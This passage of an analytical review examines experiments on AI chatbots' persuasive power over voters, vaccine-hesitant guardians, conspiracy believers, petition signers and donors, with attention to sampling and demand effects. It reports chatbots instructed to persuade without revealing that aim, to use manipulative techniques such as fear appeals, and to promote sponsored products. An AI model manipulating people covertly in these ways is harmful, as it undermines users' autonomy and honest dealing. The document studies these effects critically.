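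The contest is a more likely explanation. Most voters had probably thought little about legalising psychedelics, while by late 2024 they had spent nine years hearing about Donald Trump. In the published reviews of the manuscript, then titled *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee found any effect on views of Trump noteworthy for this reason. The ratings also fit this explanation, because Americans' final ratings were easier to predict from their first ones. A statistical model that relied mainly on people's first rating accounted for 94% of the variation in their final rating in the United States, against about 79% in Canada and Poland.

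The conversations also differed in topic. The Canadians and Poles discussed only policy, but half of the Americans discussed a candidate's character, which moved them less than policy did. Calculated from the published coefficients, the American gap was about 3.8 points for policy conversations and 1.9 for conversations about character, so 3.8 is the fairer figure to compare with the 10 points in Canada and Poland.

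The chatbots' instructions mattered even more. When Lin and colleagues told some of the Canadian and Polish chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, the gap fell to about 4.2 points in Canada and 2.2 in Poland. Changing the instructions within one country therefore altered the effect by about as much as the difference between Canada and the United States. Unlike nationality, instructions were also something they could assign at random.

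The Canadian and Polish experiments also came later, when newer models were available. In the UK, a newer release of the same model added 3.5 points to the effect, so newer models could explain part of the difference. They can't be the main explanation if the 2024 chatbot could produce the shifts seen in Massachusetts. The three models tested in Canada, from different companies, also produced similar gaps, between 8.6 and 11.0 points.

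The smaller American effects may be the study's most useful result for predicting how a chatbot would do in a real campaign, because a presidential race between two famous candidates is closer to the contests people worry about than an obscure ballot question is. The computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello lists these effects among the study's limitations, in comments collected by Science Media Centre Spain for *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*. The best reading of the four experiments is that settled opinions limit persuasion more than differences between countries do, although only an experiment that varied the contest within each country could confirm this.

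### Vaccine chatbots in Thailand, Hong Kong and Singapore

*Effectiveness of chatbots on COVID vaccine confidence and acceptance* (Lee, Dabak and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial run in three Asian locations between February and June 2022. The trial enrolled 2,045 adults responsible for a child or an older relative who was unvaccinated or had delayed vaccination. Half had access to a chatbot for up to a week and had to exchange at least ten messages with it. The other half got no chatbot.

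The chatbots were from 2022 and were built to give accurate public health information. People browsed a list of common questions or typed their own, and the answers to typed questions relied heavily on human checking. The trial still tests whether a chatbot that helps in one place can be assumed to help in another, but not how people in these places would respond to a modern language model instructed to persuade them.

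The results were mixed across Thailand, Hong Kong and Singapore. Among Thai parents, 4.3% of chatbot users became less confident that the vaccines were effective, compared with 17% of the control group. Users' confidence also declined less on two related questions, about different manufacturers and new variants. But in Hong Kong, 26% of parents who used the chatbot became less willing to have their child vaccinated, compared with 12% of the control group. In Singapore, 29% of users lost confidence in the vaccines' safety, compared with 10% of the control group. Reported child vaccination did not clearly differ between users and non-users in any of the three places.

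The figures for willingness to vaccinate a child don't support a neat division between a chatbot that worked in Thailand and one that backfired in Hong Kong and Singapore.

| Parents who became less willing | Chatbot | No chatbot | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 6 of 69 (8.7%) | 3 of 65 (4.6%) | 4.1 |
| Hong Kong | 23 of 90 (26%) | 13 of 109 (12%) | 13.6 |
| Singapore | 5 of 45 (11%) | 2 of 50 (4.0%) | 7.1 |

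Willingness fell more often among chatbot users in all three places, but only the Hong Kong result was statistically significant. Lee and colleagues did not test whether the effects differed between places. In a rough interaction test on these counts, the effects in Hong Kong and Thailand differed by 9.5 percentage points, with an interval from about −4 to 23. Chatbots may have had a different effect in Hong Kong, the same modest adverse effect in all three places, or no effect anywhere.

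Some of the trial's significant results could be due to chance because it made so many comparisons. Lee and colleagues report 34 tests of their main outcomes across five groups of guardians (three for children and two for older relatives). Even if the chatbots had no effect, we would expect one or two of these tests to be significant. The strongest Thai results, on manufacturers and variants, are unlikely to be due to chance, but the adverse results in Hong Kong (p = 0.028) and Singapore (p = 0.041) could easily be.

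One result for Thai guardians of older relatives is hard to use because the article's text and table disagree. According to the text, more chatbot users than non-users lost confidence that the vaccines prevent severe illness, but according to the table, fewer did.

Dropout is a more serious problem. Only 748 people, 37% of those randomised, were in the final analysis. Random assignment can't keep two groups comparable if most people leave and different kinds of people leave each group. Lee and colleagues also note that vaccine mandates and the Omicron wave were changing attitudes during the trial.

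They report that the chatbots worked better for ethnic minorities and for people with less education, but their regression includes ethnicity, education and chatbot use as separate predictors. It can show that minority parents' confidence rose more than other parents' did, but not that the chatbot was the reason. Testing that would require an interaction term, which compares the chatbot's effect on minority parents with its effect on other parents. The largest estimate also comes from a sample in which only nine of the 134 Thai parents belonged to an ethnic minority.

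Even with this trial included, the evidence covers a small part of the world. None of these experiments took place in Africa or Latin America, and all of them recruited adults, so they don't show how people in those regions, or teenagers anywhere, would respond.

### The AI's lead within subgroups

Comparisons within one experiment avoid some of these difficulties, because everyone gets the same treatment at about the same time. In the expert-persuader experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants into 49 subgroups by splitting them in 14 ways, by demographic, political and psychological traits. The AI was significantly more persuasive than humans in 45 of the subgroups, by 3.3 to 9.0 points. It was also more persuasive on all ten policy issues.

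The count of 45 is weak evidence about whether the lead varied, because the four subgroups without a significant result could just have been small. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran an interaction test for each of the 14 traits and corrected for the number of tests. They found that the size of the AI's lead changed with two traits, the person's initial opinion and their knowledge of the issue. The lead was 8.7 points among people fairly low on the agreement scale (the 25th percentile) and 3.7 among those fairly high on it (the 75th), though some of this difference may again reflect the limit at the top of the scale. The lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

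Both results fit the pattern in the election experiments, where people with less settled views changed them more. For the other 12 traits, the tests found no clear variation. This is reassuring, but the tests could have missed a real difference of a point or two, because interaction tests need much larger samples than tests of an average effect.

The subgroup results show that replacing a human persuader with an AI would help a campaign with almost any audience in the sample, but not that the AI would move all those audiences equally far. Suppose that in one group the AI moves people by 16 points and humans move them by 10, while in another the AI moves them by 8 and humans by 2. The AI's lead is 6 points in both groups, but it is twice as persuasive in the first. To forecast the AI's total effect, we would need to know how far it moves each audience, as well as its lead over humans.

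Lin and colleagues searched many traits at once for ones that changed the size of the effect. In Canada, the most important was trust in AI, with larger effects among people who trusted it more. In Poland, it was age, with smaller effects among older people. They describe both analyses as exploratory, and the leading trait differed between two otherwise similar experiments, so each result is better treated as a hypothesis. If trust in AI does matter, studies that sample people who are comfortable with chatbots will overestimate the average effect.

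### People who might be expected to resist

People whose beliefs are part of their political or religious identity should be the hardest for a chatbot to persuade. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) showed that a chatbot could weaken belief in conspiracy theories. The preprint reported 2,190 participants. The study's data page, which gained correction files in September 2026, now lists 2,044 believers with complete ratings in the main analyses. But many of the participants' theories, such as those about the Kennedy assassination, have no obvious connection to a person's party or faith.

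Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed there was fraud in the 2020 presidential election. In two experiments before the 2024 election, a chatbot responded to the specific claim each person had described. One version concentrated on information, and another also fitted its arguments to the person's values. Both reduced confidence in the claim, compared with an unrelated chat and with a plain statement that the claim was wrong. Their effects did not differ significantly, which is consistent with the small benefit of personalisation found in the UK.

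In a study published by the Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories. One group talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued against their belief. A second group talked with it about working from home, and a third only read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports that the debunking conversation reduced belief substantially more than either alternative. Attitudes towards Jews also improved among participants who had started with unfavourable ones.

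Both studies are evidence against the idea that identity makes people immune to argument. However, their participants were believers who had agreed to take a survey and explain their beliefs to a chatbot, and people who never enter a study may be harder to persuade.

Hopkins and colleagues also report that the people with the strongest beliefs about election fraud showed the largest decreases. Regression to the mean can produce this pattern, because the most extreme first answers tend to move furthest towards the average when people are asked again. The result therefore doesn't by itself show that chatbots work best on the most committed believers.

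The remedy is to compare strong believers who had the conversation with equally strong believers in the control group. In this invented example, the raw decreases point to the wrong conclusion:

| Belief at the start | Fall after debunking | Fall in control group | Effect of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20 points | 8 points | 12 points |
| Moderate | 13 points | 1 point | 12 points |

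Belief fell further among the strong believers, but the conversation had the same effect on both groups. An interaction test compares the two effects directly, by checking whether the last column differs between the rows.

This drift appears in the election experiments. In the Canadian experiment, Carney supporters who had rated themselves 100% likely to vote became slightly less likely to vote after talking with a chatbot that encouraged them to, while those who had started lower became more likely. Lin and colleagues attribute a similar fall in the Polish experiment to regression to the mean.

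Another Polish result is weak evidence that a bad argument drives supporters away, though Lin and colleagues are less cautious about this one. When a chatbot argued for Nawrocki without using facts, his own supporters moved 3.3 points towards his opponent. Lin and colleagues say that the chatbot caused this, but the figure is a before-and-after change in people selected for their high initial ratings, and some of those ratings would probably have fallen without any conversation.

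*Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, a University of Maryland thesis, found no detectable change in election-fraud beliefs among 15 adults who discussed election fraud with ChatGPT or 10 who discussed the best genre of music. The thesis concludes that brief factual rebuttals rarely shift beliefs rooted in distrust or partisan identity. With 25 people, however, an experiment can reliably detect only effects larger than about 1.1 standard deviations, roughly twice the AI's effect in the expert-persuader experiments. The result is compatible with no effect or with one as large as Hopkins and colleagues might have found.

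Resistance may also depend on what people think of the chatbot. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who held an economic misconception had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to persuade them of the view most economists hold. Before the conversation, the researchers assigned participants to different conditions, including one that involved heavy partisan bias. They found that the appearance of bias made the chatbot less persuasive. The same person could therefore be easy to persuade in a university's survey and much harder to persuade when the chatbot carries a party's name.

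## Who is missing from paid online samples, and how much does it matter?

Researchers can measure a chatbot's persuasive effect only on people who complete several steps. Participants join a panel, which is a pool of people who have volunteered to take paid surveys. They then choose the study from a list, consent to a conversation and finish it. If there is a follow-up, they return weeks or months later. People drop out at every step, and those who leave may be harder or easier to persuade than those who stay.

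### Where people drop out

Published dropout rates are usually low. Lin and colleagues told the referees of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* that 2,457 people answered the opening questions in the American election experiment and 2,306 finished, a loss of 6%. In the expert-persuader experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants after matching them with a partner. Follow-ups lose more people, from 16% in the election experiment to about 30% in the others.

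But these rates can't include people who never joined a panel or who saw the study and chose not to take part, because those people never reach the questionnaire. The rates may also leave out people the researchers excluded. Walter excluded anyone who failed either of two attention checks before the Ukraine conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues excluded people who failed an engagement check graded by GPT-4.

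Participants in the election study knew they would be talking with an AI. An anonymous referee suggested that someone who chooses to do that for several minutes "may be more open to new arguments", especially if they already expect to complete a task. Lin and colleagues largely accepted the point. They added to the paper that people who join panels and choose studies involving AI may show larger effects than people who don't, and that getting a candidate's opponents to talk to a chatbot at all would be a major challenge.

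In the same reply, they cited their new experiments in Canada and Poland as evidence that the results generalise. Those experiments extend the findings to other electorates, but their participants had also opted in, so this objection still applies.

In the expert-persuader experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI, so people who dislike chatbots had less reason to avoid the study. The AI still moved opinions by about 13 points. An unusual fondness for AI among participants is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect, but the sample still included only people who had agreed to a long text conversation with a stranger.

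### What random assignment protects

Researchers assign people to a persuasive or a neutral chat after most of these choices have already happened. Both groups therefore contain the same kind of willing person, and the difference between them is a fair estimate of the effect on willing people. It contains no information about anyone else. The effect in the whole population is a weighted average:

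$$\text{population effect} = w\,\Delta_{\text{willing}} + (1-w)\,\Delta_{\text{unwilling}}$$

Here $w$ is the share of people who are willing to take part, and each $\Delta$ is the average effect that the conversation has, or would have, on that group. Suppose 30% of people are willing and the conversation moves them by 10 points, while it would move the other 70% by only 2. The population effect is

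$$0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 2 = 4.4 \text{ points}$$

Experiments on willing people estimate only $\Delta_{\text{willing}}$, so the other two quantities have to be estimated from other evidence. The table holds $\Delta_{\text{willing}}$ at 10 points and varies the other two. The experiment would find an effect of 10 points in every case, however large its sample.

| Effect on unwilling people | Population effect if 30% are willing | Population effect if 10% are willing |
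|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 points | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| 5 points | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| 10 points | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 15 points | 13.5 | 14.5 |

The last row could be right. People who avoid political studies may follow politics less and have less settled views, and Lin and colleagues told the referees that the effect was consistently smaller among people more involved in politics. If panels attract the politically involved, results from panels could understate how far a conversation would move everyone else. I think the referee's guess that willing people are easier to persuade is more likely to be right about people's attitudes to AI than about their attitudes to politics.

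Dropout after random assignment is a different problem because it can bias the comparison within the sample. In the first two expert-persuader experiments, people were less likely to drop out if they had been talking with an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues used Lee bounds to check how much this could have affected the results. This worst-case calculation trims the group with fewer dropouts until both groups have lost the same share, once from the top of its ratings and once from the bottom. The AI's lead stayed above zero in both cases.

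Lin and colleagues found no sign that dropout depended on which candidate the chatbot supported. However, one referee pointed out that people who finished the conversation might be more amenable to chatbots than those who dropped out. The researchers couldn't examine this closely because their software hadn't saved unfinished conversations.

Walter checked the last step by comparing the chatbot's immediate effect in his full sample with its immediate effect among the 70% who later came back. The two were nearly identical. He could do this only because he had already measured the people who didn't return, so nobody can run the same check on people who never joined a panel.

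### Why quotas and weights don't repair it

Many of these experiments use quotas to match the sample to the public on traits such as age, gender and ethnicity. Like reweighting, quotas work only if the people in each group who took part respond to the chatbot as those who didn't would.

Suppose that in the example above, exactly 30% of every age group, gender and ethnicity is willing to take part. The sample would match the census and every weight would equal one, but the estimate would still be 10 points instead of 4.4. This is because the quotas would bring in the right number of women over 65, for example, but only from those willing to take surveys.

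Weighting on traits more closely related to willingness to chat with an AI, such as trust in AI, would help more. If a good survey of the public included the same question about trust, researchers could reweight their results to match the public's answers. Lin and colleagues found a significant effect even among people who had little trust in AI, but these people had still agreed to chat with one.

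### Do opt-in samples usually give the wrong answer?

The best reply to these concerns is that survey experiments tend to give similar results in very different samples. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, reanalysed 27 experiments that researchers had run twice, with 101,745 responses in total. The originals used nationally representative samples, mostly from a panel that recruits Americans through random phone numbers and addresses. The repeats used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay.

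Earlier work had shown that the average effects were similar in the two kinds of sample. Coppock and colleagues asked whether this was also true within 16 groups defined by age, education, gender, race, ideology and party. The effects differed significantly in 59 of 393 comparisons (15%). Chance alone would produce about 20, so some of the differences were probably real. But none of the comparisons showed significant effects in opposite directions.

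They considered two explanations: the treatments might have had about the same effect on everyone, or the effects might have varied with traits unrelated to joining Mechanical Turk. The results fit the first explanation better. Within each experiment, most groups' effects were close to the average, and the groups that moved most in one version were mostly not the ones that moved most in the other. In terms of the formula, $\Delta_{\text{willing}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{unwilling}}$ were about equal, so it hardly mattered who took part.

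This is good evidence against dismissing a result just because it came from a paid panel. It is weaker evidence about conversations with chatbots. The representative samples also consisted of people who had agreed to join a panel and answer surveys, so we can learn little from the comparison about people who refuse both. The treatments were part of ordinary online questionnaires, so nobody had to agree to a ten-minute discussion to receive one. Coppock and colleagues state that they varied only the people and kept the treatments, outcomes and setting the same.

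There is also more reason to expect variation here, because the effects of chatbots differ with people's initial opinions and their trust in AI, and trust in AI very plausibly influences who signs up. Researchers could learn about people who are reluctant to take part by varying the payment at random. A higher payment should bring in more of them, and if the average effect fell as the payment rose, that would suggest that reluctant people are harder to persuade.

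### Guessing what the researchers want

Even willing participants who work out what a study is testing may give the answer that supports it rather than say what they really think, which researchers call a demand effect. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for this by repeating five well-known political science designs with more than 12,000 participants and telling some of them the hypothesis. In one design, people chose between news stories from different outlets, and some first read that the researchers expected them to prefer an outlet friendly to their own party.

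In Mummolo and Peterson's experiments, telling participants the hypothesis did not make the effects larger. They then offered some participants an extra 25 cents for answers that supported it. On Mechanical Turk, this raised one effect by 14 percentage points and another by about 5, so participants there could adjust their answers to fit the hypothesis when paid to do so. In samples from the survey company Qualtrics, even the payment made no detectable difference.

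Some participants might have guessed the hypothesis without help, which would inflate the effects in every group. Mummolo and Peterson therefore looked at people who had correctly guessed the purpose of an earlier experiment in the same survey. These people, about 38% of the sample, showed effects 6 points larger than the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. If all of it were real and due to demand, the inflation in the average effect would be

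$$0.38 \times 6 \approx 2.3 \text{ points}$$

An error of that size would matter a lot for the American election result, where the gap between opposing chatbots was 2.9 points, but much less for an effect of 13 points.

A less reassuring explanation for these results is that participants didn't read the instructions, so they couldn't use them to please the researcher. *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a blog post, contrasts this explanation, which it attributes to a researcher named Sood, with Mummolo and Peterson's conclusion. Mummolo and Peterson's data give the explanation some support, because many participants couldn't pick the hypothesis from a list minutes after being shown it.

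If inattention protects ordinary survey experiments from demand effects, chatbot experiments have less protection. Mummolo and Peterson also give other reasons to expect small demand effects: each person sees only one version of the treatment, other questions surround it, and no experimenter is in the room to give cues. But a persuasive chatbot argues for one side for ten minutes and replies to whatever the participant writes, and the participant answers the same question before and after, so most people could guess what the study is about.

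Two chatbot experiments come closer to directly testing whether participants change their answers to help the researchers. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people the chatbot's instructions, including the stance it would argue for, the persuasive effect fell by half. If participants had mainly been trying to help, knowing that stance should have increased the effect. But they may have resisted persuasion because they assumed the researchers expected the instructions to put them on guard.

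Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, told some shoppers in advance that a chatbot would promote certain products, and labelled those products as sponsored. This lowered the share who chose a sponsored product only slightly, to 55.5%. They also offered people cash in place of the product to measure how much they valued their choices. People in the persuasion groups valued their choices at least as much as people who had chosen without persuasion, whereas anyone who had picked a product only to be agreeable should have taken the cash more readily. This is stronger evidence than a rating, because participants would have had to give up money to please the researcher.

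Walter also argues that demand effects would account for less than a third of his chatbot's effect on views about Ukraine, which was about 0.42 standard deviations, because earlier economic experiments had found an average demand effect of about 0.13. His other argument is that participants couldn't tell whether changing their mind or standing firm was the admirable response. I find this argument weaker, since a person can be unsure which response is admirable and still see which one the chatbot is meant to produce.

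Effects that last for months are harder to explain as politeness, as Hackenburg and colleagues argue from their own follow-up. But that argument applies only to the small part of the effect that lasted. The rest could have disappeared through forgetting alone or through a mixture of forgetting and fading politeness, so the follow-up doesn't show how much of the original effect was sincere.

### Attention, practice and answers written by AI

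Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, or roughly £2.80 for a 14-minute conversation. Paying people gets more attention from them than a campaign could count on. Participants' messages in the election experiments suggest that they did engage. Americans' first messages averaged 32 words, Canadians' 24 and Poles' 15, and later messages were at most slightly shorter. Inattentive participants normally make an effect look smaller, because some barely receive the treatment. Paid conversations have less of this problem, so the effects measured in them are probably larger than the same chatbot would have on someone half-reading its messages on a phone.

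Panel members also take a lot of surveys. Mummolo and Peterson cite earlier comparisons in which experienced participants showed smaller effects than newcomers, which suggests that experiments with experienced participants understate persuasion. In the expert-persuader experiments, where many people took part several times, the AI was already more persuasive than humans in participants' first sessions.

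Practice at taking surveys may matter more when participants answer the same question twice, as they do in most chatbot experiments. A 2021 article by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston recommended this design after finding that it did little to distort effects. *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments* points out that their conclusion rests on six experiments with fairly professional survey-takers. By January 2025, the article had been cited 198 times, 88 of them only to justify using the design. Asking twice could bias results in either direction, because people who remember their first answer may stick to it for consistency or take the repetition as a hint to change it.

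The newest worry is that some participants are bots, or people who let a chatbot answer for them. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the conversations, but participants could still retype a chatbot's reply or use software that types and moves the rating slider by itself. It's hard to say how common this is, because researchers can only count the AI-generated answers they recognise.

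A weighted average shows how much AI programs in the sample could distort the measured effect. Suppose a conversation moves real people by 10 points and 5% of the participants are AI programs. The measured effect is 9.5 points if the programs ignore the conversation, and 11.5 if they are very agreeable and move by 40 points. If programs made up 30% of the sample, the same two cases would give 7 and 19 points, and the experiment would no longer be a good guide to how people respond.

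## Can a short conversation get people to sign, give or buy?

People give up nothing by moving a slider, which is one reason to doubt that the results of attitude experiments hold outside them. A signature or a donation is harder to explain as politeness. In several experiments, researchers offered people such choices right after a chat. Chatbots instructed to bring about a particular choice usually had a large effect on what people chose.

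### Signing real petitions

Hackenburg and colleagues ran their two petition studies with a total of 14,779 UK adults, one in September 2025 (8,000 responses) and the other in March 2026 (9,950). Each study used eight real petitions from British organisations, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition, the treatment of mother pigs and the ban on asylum seekers working. About four-fifths of participants talked with a chatbot instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. The rest had a neutral chat about a subject such as fluoride or recycling. Conversations averaged 4.9 turns and 7 minutes.

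People counted as signers only if they then submitted their name and email address on the petition's website and agreed to receive updates from the organisation. The researchers didn't store the names, so they couldn't check whether any were invented, but this is still a much stricter measure than asking people whether they would sign.

The first study also gave participants three ways to help the organisation behind the petition financially.

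| What people could do | What it cost them | Effect of the persuasive chat |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the petition | Their name and email address | +12.8 percentage points |
| Leave the money raised with the organisation instead of moving it to GiveWell, a charity evaluator | Nothing | +11.3 percentage points |
| Give away part of their own bonus of 50p to £4 | Money | +4.9% of the bonus, or about 8p |
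| Click up to 100 times to raise 3p per click | Tedium | +2.3 clicks |

The effects on money and effort look smaller than the effect on signing, though the rows use different units. The result for clicking came partly from one petition, on child poverty, and was no longer statistically significant when Hackenburg and colleagues excluded that petition.

In the second study, the chatbots raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. They also made people 6.1 percentage points more likely to direct a 25p donation to the petition's organisation. The second study had new persuasion strategies, some newer models and two different petitions, so the larger effect on signing could have several causes. Both studies included an instruction to give people facts about the issue, which raised signing by about 12 points in the first and 16 in the second, so the new strategies can't explain the whole increase.

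Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed other randomised experiments on petitions and found that their own chatbots' effects were similar to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages. However, neither study had a group that read a leaflet about the petition, so we can't tell how many of the extra signatures required a conversation.

### The best arguments for changing minds were not the best for getting signatures

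The second study compared eight strategies. Two gave information, either about the issue or about what one person's action would achieve. The other single strategies were more like those of a fundraiser or a coach:

- stirring up empathy and moral outrage
- getting the person to plan exactly when and how they would act
- telling them they were the kind of person who acts on their values
- leading them through a series of small commitments
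- asking them to imagine regretting that they had done nothing

In the eighth condition, the chatbot had descriptions of all seven and could mix them as it liked.

The mixed strategy raised signing the most, by 23.7 percentage points, followed by planning (21.2) and small commitments (20.6). Information about the issue was among the most effective strategies for changing attitudes, but it produced the smallest increase in signing, at 16.2 points. A campaign that based its chatbot's instructions on an attitude experiment might therefore have picked the least effective of the eight strategies for collecting signatures, though it would still have achieved about two-thirds of the best strategy's effect.

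To see whether this was a general pattern, Hackenburg and colleagues compared each condition's effect on support for the petition with its effect on signing. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 conditions in the first study (five models, each with three kinds of instruction) and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship between the two effects, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The team concluded that findings about attitudes may generalise poorly to behaviour.

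Correlations based on so few points are very imprecise. The usual way to get an approximate 95% confidence interval is to transform the correlation $r$, add and subtract a margin that depends on the number of conditions $n$, and transform back:

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

For the first study this gives −0.47 to 0.55, and for the second −0.60 to 0.79. Both ranges are compatible with a moderate positive correlation, and the second is also compatible with a strong one. Noise in the estimates also pulls a correlation towards zero. In the second study, the test for differences between strategies implies that roughly 70% of the variation in their effects on signing was real and the rest was chance. The strategies also differed little in their effects on signing, which left little variation for attitudes to predict.

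The evidence on information is more convincing, because the researchers randomised whether the chatbot was told to give it. In the first study, telling the chatbot to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, against 0.07 for a set of randomly chosen instructions. The two approaches had nearly the same effect on signing (12 and 13 percentage points, respectively). In the second study, where the researchers had preregistered this comparison, the signing rate was about 4 percentage points lower with information than the average for the other seven strategies. The margin of error is about 3 points, so information probably did worse, though perhaps not by much.

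Participants' ratings of how much they had learned fit this result. In the first study, conditions in which people felt they had learned more had larger effects on attitudes (a correlation of 0.87) but not on signing (−0.15). By the same formula, the intervals are about 0.65 to 0.96 for attitudes and −0.62 to 0.39 for signing, so they don't overlap even with only 15 conditions.

The number of facts in a conversation seems to matter a great deal for attitudes, but it is a poor guide to how many people will sign. A person's attitude may still be related to whether they sign. For example, in every condition, the people who signed might be exactly those whose support had risen the most. If one condition raised those people's support by twice as much as another but produced the same number of signatures, the correlation between attitude change and signing across conditions would be close to zero,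 even though the two went together perfectly within each condition. Correlations across conditions help a campaign choose among chatbots, but they aren't direct evidence of whether the people who changed their minds also changed their behaviour.

### Persuasion and mobilisation

Some of the second study's strategies had no statistically significant effect on attitudes. The weakest moved support for the petition by 0.02 standard deviations, yet every strategy raised the signing rate by at least 16 percentage points. Many people must therefore have signed without becoming noticeably more favourable to the cause.

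Political scientists distinguish persuasion, which changes what people think, from mobilisation, which gets people to act on what they already think. Suppose 60 people in a group of 100 support a petition, but only 10 of them would sign it if left alone. If a chatbot gets 15 more supporters to sign, the signing rate rises by 15 percentage points without anyone changing their mind.

Hackenburg and colleagues split participants by their initial views and found that the conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but changed behaviour mainly among people who did. An obvious explanation is that supporters may have had little room to move up the attitude scale, but the team reports that the pattern remained when they checked for this. They had not planned the split in advance for the first study.

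They suggest that attitudes and behaviour change through different mechanisms. I think a threshold for signing could explain part of the pattern more simply. A person who moves from 2 to 4 on the scale has changed their mind a good deal but still has no reason to sign, while someone at 6 may need only a reminder and a link. The same conversation could then change the first person's rating and get the second person to sign. A threshold could also explain why information worked so well on attitudes but so poorly on signatures, if the facts mostly affected people who were still far from signing. To test this, researchers would need to compare the strategies separately among supporters and non-supporters.

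A campaign with many passive sympathisers could gain a lot from a chatbot that gets them to act, even if it changes nobody's mind. If the cause is unpopular, the campaign would first have to persuade people, and the petition studies are weaker evidence that a seven-minute chat would win it signatures.

### A similar comparison in three countries

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, also measured both beliefs and actions. Participants learned about a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements. Some discussed the subject with Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to push one side, in some cases with manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear. The comparison group turned over cards that were also biased towards one side, so the study measured the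 chatbot's effect beyond that of one-sided reading.

| Subject | Did the chatbot change beliefs more than the cards? | Did it change actions more than the cards? |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | Willingness to sign a petition, yes; donating part of a bonus, no |
| Investment | Yes | Investing part of a bonus, yes; asking to see an adviser, no |
| Supplements | Mixed | Neither asking to see an adviser nor giving up part of a bonus for a trial |

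After talking with the chatbot, people were more likely to invest their bonus but no more likely to give it to a political cause, perhaps because an investment might make a profit. The table therefore doesn't show a simple pattern in which the chatbot affected only acts that cost little.

The petition result is weaker evidence than the British one. The petitions and organisations were fictitious, and participants only said they were willing to sign, so the study measured intentions. Participants also always saw a petition that matched their final opinion, and Akbulut and colleagues counted only signatures on the chatbot's side. A signature could therefore count only if the participant ended up agreeing with the chatbot, so some of the apparent effect on behaviour may just be the change in belief measured a second time.

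Indian participants committed to action on policy and health more often than British and American participants did, although fewer of them became firmer in their beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues warn that, given the differences between countries, results from one place may not hold in another. But their tests pooled the people who talked with the chatbot and the people who read the cards, so the results don't show that the chatbot affected Indian participants differently.

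### Giving money to charity

The fourth expert-persuader experiment measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that worked for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for the same £1,000 top prize as the debaters. They were compared with Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve. After a text conversation (median length 10 minutes), each of the 2,888 participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children.

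Talking with the AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus (confidence interval 16.6 to 26.0), or about 21p per person, compared with a neutral chat. The canvassers raised them by 6.6 points (1.5 to 11.6). The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the average gift among those who gave was higher by 12.9 points of the bonus. The difference in average gift is less certain, because the AI may have attracted different donors than the canvassers did.

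The text format favoured the AI, as it did in the attitude experiments, so the result doesn't show that the AI would beat professional fundraisers going door to door.

The effect is also more than four times the 4.9 points in the first petition study, where people could also give away part of a bonus. But the chatbots in that study were trying to get a signature and had no instructions to ask for money. The charities, models and bonuses also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. The successful fundraising chatbot relied on information. Facts about what a gift achieves may work differently from facts about how serious a problem is, but Hackenburg and colleagues tested only one instruction in this experiment, so it can't show that another would have done worse.

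In the September 2026 follow-up, about four and a half months later, they gave the participants a new £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision, and the difference between them was 1.4 points (−2.2 to 5.0). If the AI's lead of 14.7 points had faded as much as its effect on policy attitudes did, about 15% would have remained:

$$0.15 \times 14.7 \approx 2.2 \text{ points}$$

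That is well within the interval, so the follow-up doesn't show that donations fade faster than opinions. Fading also matters less for a donation than for a vote, because a vote depends on what someone thinks on election day, while a charity keeps the money even if the donor later changes their mind. The follow-up does suggest that one conversation doesn't turn people into regular givers.

### Advice without an instruction to persuade

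In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and had them decide how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, some discussed the donation with ChatGPT-5.5, which had no side to argue for, some discussed it with another participant, and others got no advice.

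| Advice | Average donation if they won |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.80 |
| Another participant | £28.30 |
| None | £30.40 |

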